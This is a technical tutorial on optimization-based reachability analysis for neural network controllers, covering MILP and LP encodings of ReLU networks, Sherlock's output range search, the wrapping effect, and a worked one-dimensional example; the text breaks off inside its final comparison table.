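# Optimization-based output range analysis in closed-loop reachability

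## The task: bounding where a network-controlled system can go

Closed-loop reachability analysis is a way to prove that a controlled physical system avoids unsafe states, such as collisions. It computes a region containing every state the system can enter over a given time, from any of its possible starting states. If that region contains no collisions, none can happen in the mathematical model of the system. The controller here is a neural network that reads quantities such as position, speed and angle and outputs a command for a motor or a rudder. Optimization-based methods find the region with a solver, a program that searches for the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints. The quantity may be a coordinate of the system's next state or the network's output. In the second case, the smallest and largest values give the network's output range, an interval that contains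 every output over a given set of inputs.

Testing gives a weaker result. As Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) observe in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a network's input space is effectively infinite, so good behaviour on a large sample does not guarantee good behaviour on untested inputs. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) add in *OVERT* that there may be rare, catastrophic failures that only clever test schemes would find.

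### The sampled closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. In continuous time, a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u, w)$ describes how the plant's state $x$ changes, depending on the state itself, the control input $u$ and a disturbance $w$, such as wind. The controller acts only at regular intervals. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019), the network reads the state at the start of each period and computes an input, which stays constant until the next period while the plant moves. The paper assumes that this computation takes no time. Its motivating example, TORA, is a rotating mass driven by a motor, with four state variables, one control input, a period of one time unit and a controller of 300 neurons.

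The plant and controller form a closed loop because the controller's output drives the plant and the plant's state is the controller's next input. Together they define a single map from the state at one time step to the state at the next, $x_{t+1} = h(x_t)$. Sidrane and colleagues start directly from such an update rule. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) derives one from a differential equation by forward Euler integration, which moves the state along its current rate of change for a short time. This simplifies the computation, but the resulting proof holds only for the Euler version, whose closed-loop behaviour differs from that of the continuous system.

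### Reachable sets, safety and goals

A useful proof covers many starting points at once, so the analysis begins with an initial set $X_0$. The reachable set $R_t$ contains all states that the closed loop can be in after $t$ steps from any start in $X_0$. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, define it by the recursion

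$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = h(R_t),$$

where applying $h$ to a set means applying it to every member and collecting the results. With a disturbance in the model, one collects the results for every admissible disturbance as well.

A safety property requires the state to stay out of a forbidden set $A_t$ at every step up to a final step $N$, that is, $R_t \cap A_t = \emptyset$ for all $t \le N$. A goal-reaching property requires the system to reach a goal set $G$. In Sidrane and colleagues' pendulum example, the safety property is that the angle stays above −5° throughout the first ten steps, and the goal-reaching property is that it rises above −5° at some point during those steps. Definitions of arrival differ slightly. Everett and colleagues require the whole reachable set to lie inside $G$ at step $N$. Akinwande and colleagues let each trajectory arrive at its own time, but their test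 requires the whole set to lie inside $G$ at a single step, so a system whose trajectories arrive at different times can satisfy the definition but fail the test.

A one-dimensional system, small enough to work by hand, makes this concrete. The plant is

$$x' = x + 2u,$$

where the prime marks the value one step later and not a derivative. The controller is a network with two neurons of the most common kind, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$:

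$$u = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

At $x = 1$ the two neurons output 1.5 and 0.5, so $u = -0.5$ and the next state is 0. At $x = 0.25$ they output 0.75 and 0, so $u = -0.25$ and the next state is $-0.25$. In general the network outputs $-x$, clipped to the interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

Let the initial set be $[-1, 1]$. A state between −0.5 and 0.5 receives $u = -x$ and moves to $-x$. A state between 0.5 and 1 receives $u = -0.5$ and moves to $x - 1$, which lies between −0.5 and 0. A state between −1 and −0.5 receives $u = 0.5$ and moves to $x + 1$, which lies between 0 and 0.5. After one step the reachable set is therefore exactly $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Every state in that interval then changes sign at each step, so the true reachable set keeps a radius of 0.5 at every later step.

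For a larger system, the sets $R_t$ cannot be read off like this, so the analysis uses overapproximations $\hat{R}_t$, which contain every state in $R_t$ and possibly more. If $\hat{R}_t$ contains $R_t$, then any set that contains $h(\hat{R}_t)$ also contains $R_{t+1}$ and can serve as $\hat{R}_{t+1}$, and so on up to the last step. If $\hat{R}_t$ does not intersect the forbidden set, neither does $R_t$, so an overapproximation is enough to prove safety. If $\hat{R}_t$ does intersect the forbidden set, the result is inconclusive, because the shared states may all lie outside $R_t$.

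### What the solver is asked

Suppose $\hat{R}_t$ is a box, that is, an interval for each state variable. Computing the next box takes two optimization problems per variable, which find the smallest and largest values the variable can take after one step from any state in $\hat{R}_t$. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) sets up the step this way. The difficulty of each problem depends on the constraints that describe the plant and controller.

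The easy case is a linear program (LP), in which the objective and all constraints are linear. For example, the maximum of $x + y$ subject to $2x + 2y \le 3$ and $0 \le x, y \le 1$ is 1.5, reached at $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$ among other points. Algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, so running time grows moderately with problem size.

If $x$ and $y$ must be whole numbers, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole. The point $(1, 1)$ breaks the constraint because $2 + 2 = 4$, so the best value is 1. A solver typically finds this by splitting the problem into cases. It solves the LP, gets 1.5 with $y$ fractional, and tries $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ separately. The case $x = 0$ gives 1. The case $x = 1$ still gives 1.5, so the solver splits again on $y$, gets 1 for $y = 0$ and no solution for $y = 1$, and stops. Each split can double the number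 of cases. MILPs are NP-hard in general, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on the worst instances. The analysis uses whole-number variables because a variable restricted to 0 and 1 can record whether a ReLU neuron is off or on.

Going back from the second problem to the first is a relaxation, which replaces a hard constraint with a weaker, easier one that every true solution still satisfies. The relaxed optimum, 1.5, can never fall below the true optimum, 1. Solving this single LP proves that $x + y$ stays under 2, but it cannot prove that $x + y$ stays at or below 1, although that is true. Likewise, an overapproximated reachable set can prove some bounds but may be too loose to prove others that are true.

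### Why the exact set is out of reach

Whether a plant can reach a given state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. Hainry's *Reachability in linear dynamical systems* states this result for dynamical systems and proves that reachability is decidable for linear continuous-time systems. The proof of the general result constructs a differential equation that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. If the target set encodes the machine's halting configurations, an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do (*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, 2009). Polynomial differential equations are enough for this construction, according to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018).

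Dutta and colleagues cite the undecidability result as their reason for overapproximating, although they pose the problem over a finite time horizon. The halting argument does not directly apply there, because a machine may run for any number of steps before it halts, and a system simulating it at a fixed speed can complete only a limited number within the horizon. The difficulty over a finite horizon is that nonlinear differential equations seldom have closed-form solutions, and a box of starting states evolves into a set with curved sides that no short list of linear constraints describes exactly.

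The network itself makes the task harder. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. NP-complete problems are among the hardest whose solutions can be checked quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

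One half of the NP-completeness proof must show that every "yes" answer has a short certificate. The 2017 proof used the input itself as the certificate but didn't show that it can be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, every neuron is a linear function and the question is an LP. The other half must show hardness, which it does by encoding a logical formula as a network whose inputs stand for true and false. Linear constraints can confine an input to the range from 0 to 1 but cannot exclude the values in between, so the proof attaches a small sub-network to each input as a filter. The original filter let some intermediate values through, while the replacement outputs zero only at 0 and 1. The repaired proof also gives a stronger result, that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer and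 a single output.

The certificate also shows how the computation grows with the number of ReLUs. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, each with its own LP, and for a fixed number of ReLUs the total effort is polynomial. The two-neuron controller above has four patterns, one of which is impossible because the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off. A 300-neuron controller such as TORA's has up to $2^{300}$. Only unstable neurons, whose input can be either negative or positive over the set, add patterns, because the rest have a fixed state. Smaller sets tend to have fewer unstable neurons, so a tight reachable set makes the next step faster to compute, besides being more informative.

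### The wrapping effect

Errors compound when each step of the analysis starts from the set computed at the previous step. For example, a plant with two state variables might rotate its state by 45° at each step, starting from the square with both coordinates in $[-1, 1]$. After one step the true set is a diamond of the same area, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and twice the area. If the next step starts from that whole box, the following box has half-width 2, although the true set is the original square again. After eight steps, or one full turn, the true half-width is 1 and the computed one is 16. If the safe limit is 3 in each coordinate, the system is always safe because neither coordinate ever exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, but the computed box exceeds the limit at the fourth step, so the analysis can no longer prove safety.

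This growth of error is called the wrapping effect. It comes from concretizing, which means enclosing the reachable set in an explicit box or polytope and starting the next step from that shape. A symbolic step instead stays inside the optimization problem as a set of constraints. In the rotation example, writing the state after eight steps as a function of the starting state and optimizing over the original square gives the exact half-width of 1. With a network in the loop, eight symbolic steps put eight copies of the network in one problem, and the number of possible on-off patterns multiplies with each copy.

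When an analysis that passed only output ranges to the plant failed after two control steps on TORA, Dutta and colleagues blamed this effect. Akinwande and colleagues, who report their sets as boxes, think it is also the likely reason their tool did worse than CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, on vehicle models whose heading turns. One can also cut the initial set into small cells and analyze each separately, but Sidrane and colleagues point out that the number of cells can scale poorly with the number of state variables.

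### What the methods trade

A method is sound if it never excludes a behaviour that can occur. A proof requires soundness, so every method here aims to keep it and trades tightness against solver time. A bound is tight if it contains little beyond the true values. Suppose the one-dimensional system must keep $x$ within 0.6 of zero from the first step on. An enclosure of radius 0.55 proves this. An enclosure of radius 0.7 is also sound but too loose to prove it, and one of radius 0.45 would be unsound because the state can be 0.5.

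Liu and colleagues call a solver complete only if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where one exists. Overapproximation gives up completeness for speed. How tight the overapproximation must be depends on the margin that the requirement leaves. The usual ways to tighten it, symbolic steps and partitioning the initial set, both take more computation than plain one-step methods, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025).

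### From single networks to closed loops

Researchers first analyzed networks in isolation. In 2017 Lomuscio and Maganti encoded ReLU networks as MILPs, and Dutta and co-authors then combined this encoding with local search in Sherlock, a tool that computes output ranges. In 2019 Dutta and colleagues extended the analysis to continuous-time closed loops. Over a small region of states, they replaced the network with a polynomial plus an error interval, together called a polynomial rule.

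Two approaches for discrete-time systems followed in 2021. Everett and colleagues treated linear plants with a method now known as Reach-LP, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions of its input and solves LPs. Sidrane and colleagues represented the network exactly and bounded the nonlinear plant with piecewise-linear functions, which gives MILPs.

Both lines of research are active. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates linear bounds on the controller with a polynomial enclosure of the plant's motion over each control period. Akinwande and colleagues divide current tools into propagative ones, which push a set forward step by step, and combinatorial ones, which pass the plant and network together to a MILP solver. They judge that propagative tools lose too much precision and combinatorial tools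 do not scale to large networks. Their tool, CLIPPER, replaces the MILP solver with fast linear bounds computed on GPUs and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. On a 50-step model of a wheeled vehicle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 16,348 for the implementation of OVERT and 13 for CORA, a propagative tool.

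## Computing the controller's output range

Finding the range of a controller's output $F(x)$ over a set of inputs takes two optimization problems, one to maximize $F(x)$ and one to minimize it. In a ReLU network, the weighted sums are linear but the ReLUs are not. Linear constraints can describe each ReLU exactly if one binary variable is added, which makes both problems mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs).

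### One binary variable per ReLU

Let $z$ be a neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and let $y = \max(0, z)$ be its output. When the neuron is off, $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$. When it is on, $z \ge 0$ and $y = z$. The variable $a$ records the state, 0 for off and 1 for on:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le M a, \qquad y \le z + M(1 - a).$$

With $a = 0$, the first and third constraints together give $y = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. The fourth becomes $y \le z + M$, which excludes nothing as long as $M \ge -z$. With $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints together give $y = z$, and the first then requires $z \ge 0$. The third becomes $y \le M$, which excludes nothing as long as $M \ge z$. This is the big-M encoding, a standard technique in optimization. Dutta, Jha and colleagues applied it to every neuron of a network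 in the first version of Sherlock, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

The constant $M$ must be at least the maximum of $|z|$ over the input set. In the one-dimensional example, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, the first neuron's input $x + 0.5$ reaches 1.5 and the second neuron's input $x - 0.5$ reaches −1.5, so $M = 1.5$ is enough. With $M = 0.8$, no value of $y$ would satisfy the first neuron's constraints for $x$ above 0.3, or the second neuron's for $x$ below −0.3. The solver would exclude those inputs and report a range of $[-0.3, 0.3]$ with no sign of an error, even though the controller outputs 0.5 at $x = -1$.

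A huge $M$ avoids this error, but it slows the solver down. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used each neuron's own bounds instead. If $l \le z \le u$ for every input in the set, the last two constraints can be

$$y \le u a, \qquad y \le z - l(1 - a).$$

Checking the same two cases shows that this version is also exact. With $a = 0$, the last constraint becomes $y \le z - l$, which excludes nothing because $z \ge l$. With $a = 1$, the other upper bound on $y$ becomes $y \le u$, which excludes nothing because $z \le u$.

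### Why the constant matters

The two versions differ in their LP relaxations, in which $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1. A looser relaxation can force the MILP solver to split more often.

The first neuron of the example has an input in $[-0.5, 1.5]$. When the input is 0, the true output is also 0. With the neuron's own bounds, the relaxed constraints are $y \le 1.5a$ and $y \le 0.5(1 - a)$, and the largest $y$ they allow is 0.375, at $a = 0.25$. With $M = 100$, the constraints are $y \le 100a$ and $y \le 100(1 - a)$, and the largest $y$ they allow is 50, at $a = 0.5$.

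Eliminating $a$ from the version with own bounds leaves three inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the $(z, y)$ plane, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$, so no set of linear constraints on $z$ and $y$ alone can be tighter.

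Constraints that involve a neuron's separate inputs, as well as their weighted sum, can sometimes give a tighter relaxation than big-M. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) describes a formulation that divides the weighted sum into $P$ partial sums, each with its own variable. Its relaxation is as tight as big-M when $P = 1$ and the tightest possible for a single neuron when each input has its own part, but every LP grows with $P$. A larger $P$ therefore shortens the total solving time only if the solver saves more time on splits than it loses on larger LPs.

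### Finding each neuron's bounds

A quick way to choose $M$ is to use the norm of a layer's weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. This norm is a Lipschitz constant, meaning it limits how much the layer's output can change per unit of change in its input. The example's hidden layer has norm 1, its input is at most 1 in size and its constants are ±0.5, so $|z|$ cannot exceed 1.5. Dutta and colleagues estimated $M$ from such norms and the box around the input set. The estimate is symmetric around zero, so it does not reflect that the first neuron's input never falls below −0.5.

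Interval arithmetic gives each neuron its own pair of bounds. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the sum $Wz + b$ has midpoint $W\mu + b$ and half-width $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For the first neuron this gives $0.5 \pm 1$. These bounds are exact, as they are for the first layer of any network whose inputs range over a box, because those inputs vary independently. Later layers receive inputs that depend on each other, which interval arithmetic does not account for. Sosnin and Tsay note that the bounds weaken exponentially with depth.

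Linear programming recovers part of the dependence. For each neuron, one LP minimizes $z$ and another maximizes it, with every earlier ReLU replaced by its triangle relaxation. Solving MILPs instead gives exact bounds, but the problems for neurons in late layers are nearly as hard as the original one. Sosnin and Tsay also consider a compromise that computes bounds one layer at a time from the previous layer's bounds. For a fixed layer width, the computation time of this method grows linearly with depth, while that of exact bounds grows exponentially.

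Stable neurons need no binary variable, because $y = 0$ if $u \le 0$ and $y = z$ if $l \ge 0$. Only unstable neurons, with $l < 0 < u$, need one. Tjeng and colleagues therefore computed bounds with interval arithmetic first, then ran LPs only for neurons whose state was still undecided, since tighter bounds on a stable neuron do not change the encoding.

They measured the effect of these choices by checking whether an image classifier with 4,804 ReLUs keeps its label when an image changes slightly. The full method took 3.52 seconds per image on average. Skipping the interval stage raised the average to 7.77 seconds, and replacing $l$ and $u$ by $-M$ and $M$, with $M$ the larger of $-l$ and $u$, raised it to 4,598 seconds. Most of that last increase came from computing the bounds, which took 4,465 seconds, but the final search also slowed from 0.08 to 133 seconds. The slowdown may differ for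 a controller, which has far fewer inputs than an image classifier.

In another test, they computed neuron bounds once for all possible images instead of for the small set around each one. The average time per image rose to 58 seconds, plus 3,593 seconds to compute the reusable bounds. The equivalent in closed-loop analysis would be to bound the neurons once over the whole state space and reuse those bounds at every time step.

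The number of unstable neurons predicted running time better than network size did. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, about 312 of them possibly unstable, took 46 seconds per image. One with 4,804 ReLUs, about 546 of them possibly unstable, took 136 seconds.

### The range of the example controller

The one-dimensional controller computes $F = 0.5 - y_1 + y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the outputs of its two neurons. Both neurons are unstable over $x \in [-1, 1]$. The triangle relaxation gives $y_1 \le 0.75(x + 1)$ and $y_2 \le 0.25(x + 1)$.

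In the LP, $F$ is largest when $y_1$ is as small and $y_2$ as large as the constraints allow. At $x = -0.5$ the smallest $y_1$ is 0 and the largest $y_2$ is 0.125, so $F = 0.625$. Moving $x$ in either direction lowers $F$. The true value of $y_2$ at that point is 0, so the relaxation overshoots by 0.125. By symmetry, the smallest relaxed output is −0.625.

The MILP solver removes the excess by branching once for each end of the range. At the relaxed maximum, the second neuron's binary variable is 0.25. Setting it to 0 forces $y_2 = 0$, so $F$ is at most 0.5. Setting it to 1 forces $x \ge 0.5$, where $F$ is at most −0.5. The maximum is therefore 0.5, and the same argument with the first neuron gives a minimum of −0.5.

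| Method | Output range for $x \in [-1, 1]$ |
|---|---|
| MILP | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| LP with each neuron's own bounds | [−0.625, 0.625] |
| LP with $M = 1.5$ | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 1] |
| LP with $M = 100$ | [−50, 50] |

All five are sound. Interval arithmetic reaches 1 by combining $y_1 = 0$, which requires $x \le -0.5$, with $y_2 = 0.5$, which requires $x = 1$. The LP with own bounds uses the same $x$ for both neurons. Each triangle is the best possible for its neuron, but the LP still does not give the exact range because it relaxes the neurons separately.

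### Sherlock's local and global search

A single MILP can find the maximum, but solving it can be slow. The solver splits the problem into cases, and the LP relaxation of each case gives an upper bound on the maximum in that case. The solver discards a case when this bound is no higher than the value of the best feasible solution found so far, so finding a good solution early saves a lot of computation. Sherlock finds such solutions by exploiting the shape of $F$, which a general-purpose solver does not use.

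The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a polyhedron, on which $F$ is linear. Sherlock finds the maximum of $F$ over an input set $P$, with tolerance $\delta$, as follows.

1. Pick a point $x$ in $P$ and evaluate $F(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $F$ at $x$ by multiplying the weight matrices together, with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero.
3. Solve an LP that maximizes the linear function with this gradient over the part of $P$ that shares the on-off pattern of $x$. The solution usually lies on the region's boundary, so a small random nudge moves the search into a neighbouring region. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the improvement becomes negligible.
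4. Let $v$ be the value reached. Ask the MILP solver whether any point in $P$ has an output of at least $v + \delta$. The solver may stop at the first such point and need not find the best one.
5. If it finds a point, go back to step 2 from there. If it proves that none exists, return $v + \delta$.

In the example, suppose the search for the maximum starts at $x = 0.25$. There the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the gradient is −1 and the region is $-0.5 \le x \le 0.5$. The LP moves to $x = -0.5$, where $F = 0.5$. The output is flat to the left of that point, so local search stops. With $\delta = 0.01$, the solver then checks whether any input gives at least 0.51. The root relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.625, so the solver needs one split to rule this out. With $\delta = 0.2$, the threshold would be 0.7, and the relaxation alone would show that no input reaches it.

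Starting at $x = 0.75$ shows why the global step is necessary. Both neurons are active there and their slopes cancel, so the output is −0.5 and the gradient is zero. Local search cannot leave this plateau. The MILP query searches for an input whose output is at least −0.49. Any point it returns lies to the left of the plateau, where local search can usually continue to 0.5.

### The guarantee

Let $F^*$ be the true maximum over $P$, which exists because $F$ is continuous and $P$ is closed and bounded. Sherlock's answer is never below $F^*$ and never more than $\delta$ above it. The proof takes three lines:

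- The last query had no solution, so no input in $P$ has an output of $v + \delta$ or more, and $F^* < v + \delta$.
- The value $v$ is the output at a real input in $P$, so $v \le F^*$.
- The returned value is $v + \delta$, so it lies between $F^*$ and $F^* + \delta$.

The search also terminates, because every successful query raises the value by at least $\delta$ and local search never lowers it. Starting from a value $v_0$, the search makes at most $(F^* - v_0)/\delta$ successful queries before one fails. In the example, starting at −0.5 with $\delta = 0.001$ allows up to 1,000 successful queries, though far fewer are likely.

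This bound limits the number of queries but not the time that each one takes. The last query is the hardest kind, because the solver must rule out every case instead of stopping at the first solution it finds. The proof also assumes that the solver is correct when it reports "infeasible", which depends on its numerical tolerances. If a solver runs out of time while maximizing the output, it still provides the best output found and the highest LP bound among the open cases. That LP bound is a valid upper bound on the output, and it gets closer to the best output found as the solver continues. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening et al., 2018) calls results of this kind anytime approximate guarantees.

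### The 2017 experiments

Dutta and colleagues first tested Sherlock on networks with random weights, with inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and a 20-minute limit. They varied the number of layers, the number of neurons and the density (the fraction of nonzero weights), using 100 networks for each setting.

Density affected how many networks Sherlock could solve as much as size did. With ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 of the 100 networks at density 0.05, eight at 0.2 and none at 0.5. Much smaller networks also became hard to solve as density increased. With five inputs and eight layers of ten neurons, it solved all 100 at density 0.2 but only 40 at 0.95.

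Sherlock handled trained networks more easily. It was tested on six networks trained to reproduce known functions of two variables, and took 1.9 seconds for a single layer of 100 neurons and 9 minutes 48 seconds for six layers of 250. The largest trained network had six times as many neurons as the random networks on which Sherlock failed at density 0.5, but it had two inputs rather than ten, so training may not explain the whole difference.

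One test involved a controller. The plant was

$$\dot{x} = z^3 - y, \qquad \dot{y} = z, \qquad \dot{z} = u,$$

where $u$ is the control input. The network had three inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons, and training data from a model predictive controller, which plans its commands by solving an optimization problem at each step. For states in $[-0.5, 0.5]^3$, Sherlock computed an output range of $[-2.68772, 3.00263]$. With a tolerance of $10^{-3}$, each end lies within 0.001 of the true extreme. Such a result can show that a command never exceeds what a motor or throttle is rated for. It does not show where the plant goes.

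The comparison tool was Reluplex, a 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues that extends the simplex method for linear programs with rules for ReLUs. Sherlock solved more of the random networks in every setting except the one where neither tool solved any. For example, at density 0.5 on the networks with eight layers of ten neurons, Sherlock solved 64 and Reluplex solved 12, although Sherlock had failed to solve eight of those 12. Reluplex finished only two of the six trained networks within an hour, and one of those took it 13 minutes 58 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for Sherlock.

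The two algorithms were not tested on equal terms. Reluplex answers only yes-or-no questions, so the researchers found each range by calling it repeatedly, halving the remaining interval until it was $10^{-2}$ wide. That tolerance is ten times looser than Sherlock's, which favours Reluplex, but the repeated calls put it at a disadvantage. Many Reluplex runs also ended in a software error before the time limit. The tests show that Sherlock was the more practical tool for computing ranges in 2017, but they are weaker evidence about which search strategy is better.

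### Larger networks in the published version

The 2018 version of *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, used Reluplex only to confirm a range that Sherlock had already computed. Reluplex confirmed the range for six of 16 networks and ended with an internal error on the other ten.

The more informative comparison was with the same MILP solver, Gurobi, solving the whole problem at once without local search. Most of the 16 networks were closed loops written out as one network, which chained a controller and a network model of the plant over several steps. The tolerance was $5 \times 10^{-2}$, fifty times looser than in 2017. *Sherlock*, a later survey of the tool by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, reprints the results. The table gives the single-core CPU time for seven of the networks.

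| Layers | Neurons | Sherlock | Single MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 min 20 s | 36 s |
| 8 | 778 | 12.5 s | 4.3 s |
| 9 | 1,527 | 56 s | 2 min 11 s |
| 14 | 2,292 | 8 min 11 s | 1 h 1 min |
| 19 | 3,057 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min |
| 24 | 3,822 | 5 h 57 min | timeout |
| 127 | 6,845 | 3 min 27 s | timeout |

Local search saved time on the larger networks and mostly added a little on the others. The last row shows that size alone is a poor predictor of running time. On the 127-layer network, local search from the first sample reached the true maximum, and the first LP relaxation was tight enough to certify it, so the solver never had to split. The 24-layer network has little more than half as many neurons but took about a hundred times as long. Using 23 cores often increased the total CPU time, to more than 72 hours for the 24-layer network. The researchers suspected that parallel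 threads explore cases that a single thread would have discarded.

The same work covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. It replaces the curve with straight segments, each with an error margin that contains the true curve, and uses one binary variable per segment. The range remains sound, but its tightness is limited by how closely the segments fit the curve. For controllers with several outputs, Sherlock bounds each output separately, which gives a box. It can also bound combinations such as the sum of two outputs, and these bounds cut off corners of the box that the controller never reaches.

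### From MILP solvers to propagated bounds

Later methods try to reduce either the size of the problem or the computation needed for each case. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2019), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, build a network with fewer neurons, whose weights are intervals and whose output range contains that of the original. They then solve a MILP for this smaller network, which gives a somewhat looser range.

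Branch-and-bound verifiers keep the splitting but can replace the LP in each case with a method that needs less computation, such as CLIPPER, which carries one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound through the network. For an unstable neuron, the upper bound is the upper side of the triangle, and the lower bound can be $y \ge \alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

In the example, the slope $\alpha$ for the first neuron gives

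$$F \le 0.5 - \alpha(x + 0.5) + 0.25(x + 1).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side reaches 1 somewhere in $[-1, 1]$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.625, the same as from the LP. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent, and Sosnin and Tsay report that its converged bounds equal those of the LP relaxation. Stopping early gives a looser bound, but it is still sound because every slope in the allowed range is valid. If 0.625 is too loose, fixing the second neuron off or on gives the exact bound, as it did in the MILP.

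Exact MILPs remain a reasonable choice for small controllers. According to Sosnin and Tsay, networks that imitate model predictive control of linear systems with few state variables typically need fewer than 100 neurons. Solving the MILP takes more computation when one problem covers several time steps, because each step adds another copy of the network with looser bounds on its input.

### Why sampling gives no guarantee

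Some methods skip the constraints and search for extreme outputs by trying different inputs. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated annealing. The algorithm proposes a random step from the current input and reflects any step that leaves the input box back inside. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse value with a probability that shrinks as a "temperature" parameter falls. It returns the best value found. The algorithm uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture.

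The largest value annealing finds is the output at an actual input, so it can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it. It is therefore not guaranteed to be the upper bound that a safety proof requires. Rojas and colleagues prove that the search converges to the optimum in probability as the number of steps goes to infinity, but they derive no convergence rate for a finite run. They also note that practitioners usually lower the temperature geometrically, while the classical guarantees of reaching the global optimum apply to much slower, logarithmic schedules.

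A small change to the example shows how a search can fail. Three extra ReLUs can add a spike to the controller's output at $x = -0.7495$, 0.001 wide and 0.5 high:

$$1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.75) - 2000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.7495) + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.749).$$

The true maximum is now 1. A thousand uniform samples from $[-1, 1]$ have about a 61% chance of missing the spike, in which case they would suggest a maximum of 0.5. Gradients do not point towards the spike because the output is flat on both sides of it. A MILP query for an output of at least 0.51 would return a point on the spike.

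Sampled outputs are still useful alongside a sound bound because they show how loose it can be. For the original controller, the largest sampled output is 0.5 and the LP's upper bound is 0.625, so the LP overestimates the maximum by at most 0.125. Knowing this limit helps in deciding whether to solve a MILP to remove the overestimate.

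## Feeding the range to the plant, and why it usually fails

Once a tool such as Sherlock can bound the controller's output, the obvious way to analyze the closed loop is to pass those bounds to a second tool that bounds the plant's motion. From an enclosure $\hat{R}_t$ of the current states, this direct combination works as follows:

1. Compute an interval $U_t$ that contains the output $F(x)$ for every $x$ in $\hat{R}_t$.
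2. Let the plant start at any state in $\hat{R}_t$ and receive any input in $U_t$, and enclose all the states it can reach by the end of the step.
3. Take that enclosure as $\hat{R}_{t+1}$ and repeat.

Neither tool needs changes, because the range tool does not involve the plant and the plant tool treats the control input as unknown but bounded.

The method is sound because step 2 covers the pair $(x, F(x))$ for every $x$ in $\hat{R}_t$, so $\hat{R}_{t+1}$ contains every possible next state.

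Step 2 also covers state-action pairs that never occur together. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) explicitly assumes that, from any point in the set, the network may give any action within the bound. A proof by this method therefore holds for every controller whose outputs stay within $U_t$, including one that always pushes the plant the wrong way. As a result, the method cannot prove a plant safe if its safety depends on the controller pushing it the right way.

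### The running example

Over $[-1, 1]$ the exact output range of the example controller is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The plant is $x' = x + 2u$, so combining the two ranges gives a largest next state of $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. This pairs $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when $x \le -0.5$. At $x = 1$ it outputs −0.5, and the next state is 0.

The next step starts from $[-2, 2]$. The controller clips its output, so the range is still $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The radius grows to 3, then 4, and so on without limit.

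The remedy is to optimize over the state and the output in one problem. The MILP that computed the range already contains $x$, $u$ and the two neurons, so only the objective changes, from $u$ to the next state $x + 2u$. The LP relaxation has a maximum of 0.75, at $x = -0.5$. The solver then splits on the second neuron. With that neuron off, the maximum is 0.5, and with it on, $x$ is at least 0.5 and the next state is at most 0. The maximum is therefore 0.5 and, by symmetry, the minimum is −0.5. Over $[-0.5, 0.5]$ both neurons are stable, so every later step is a plain LP that gives the same interval.

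| Step | True radius | Direct combination, exact range | State and output in one MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
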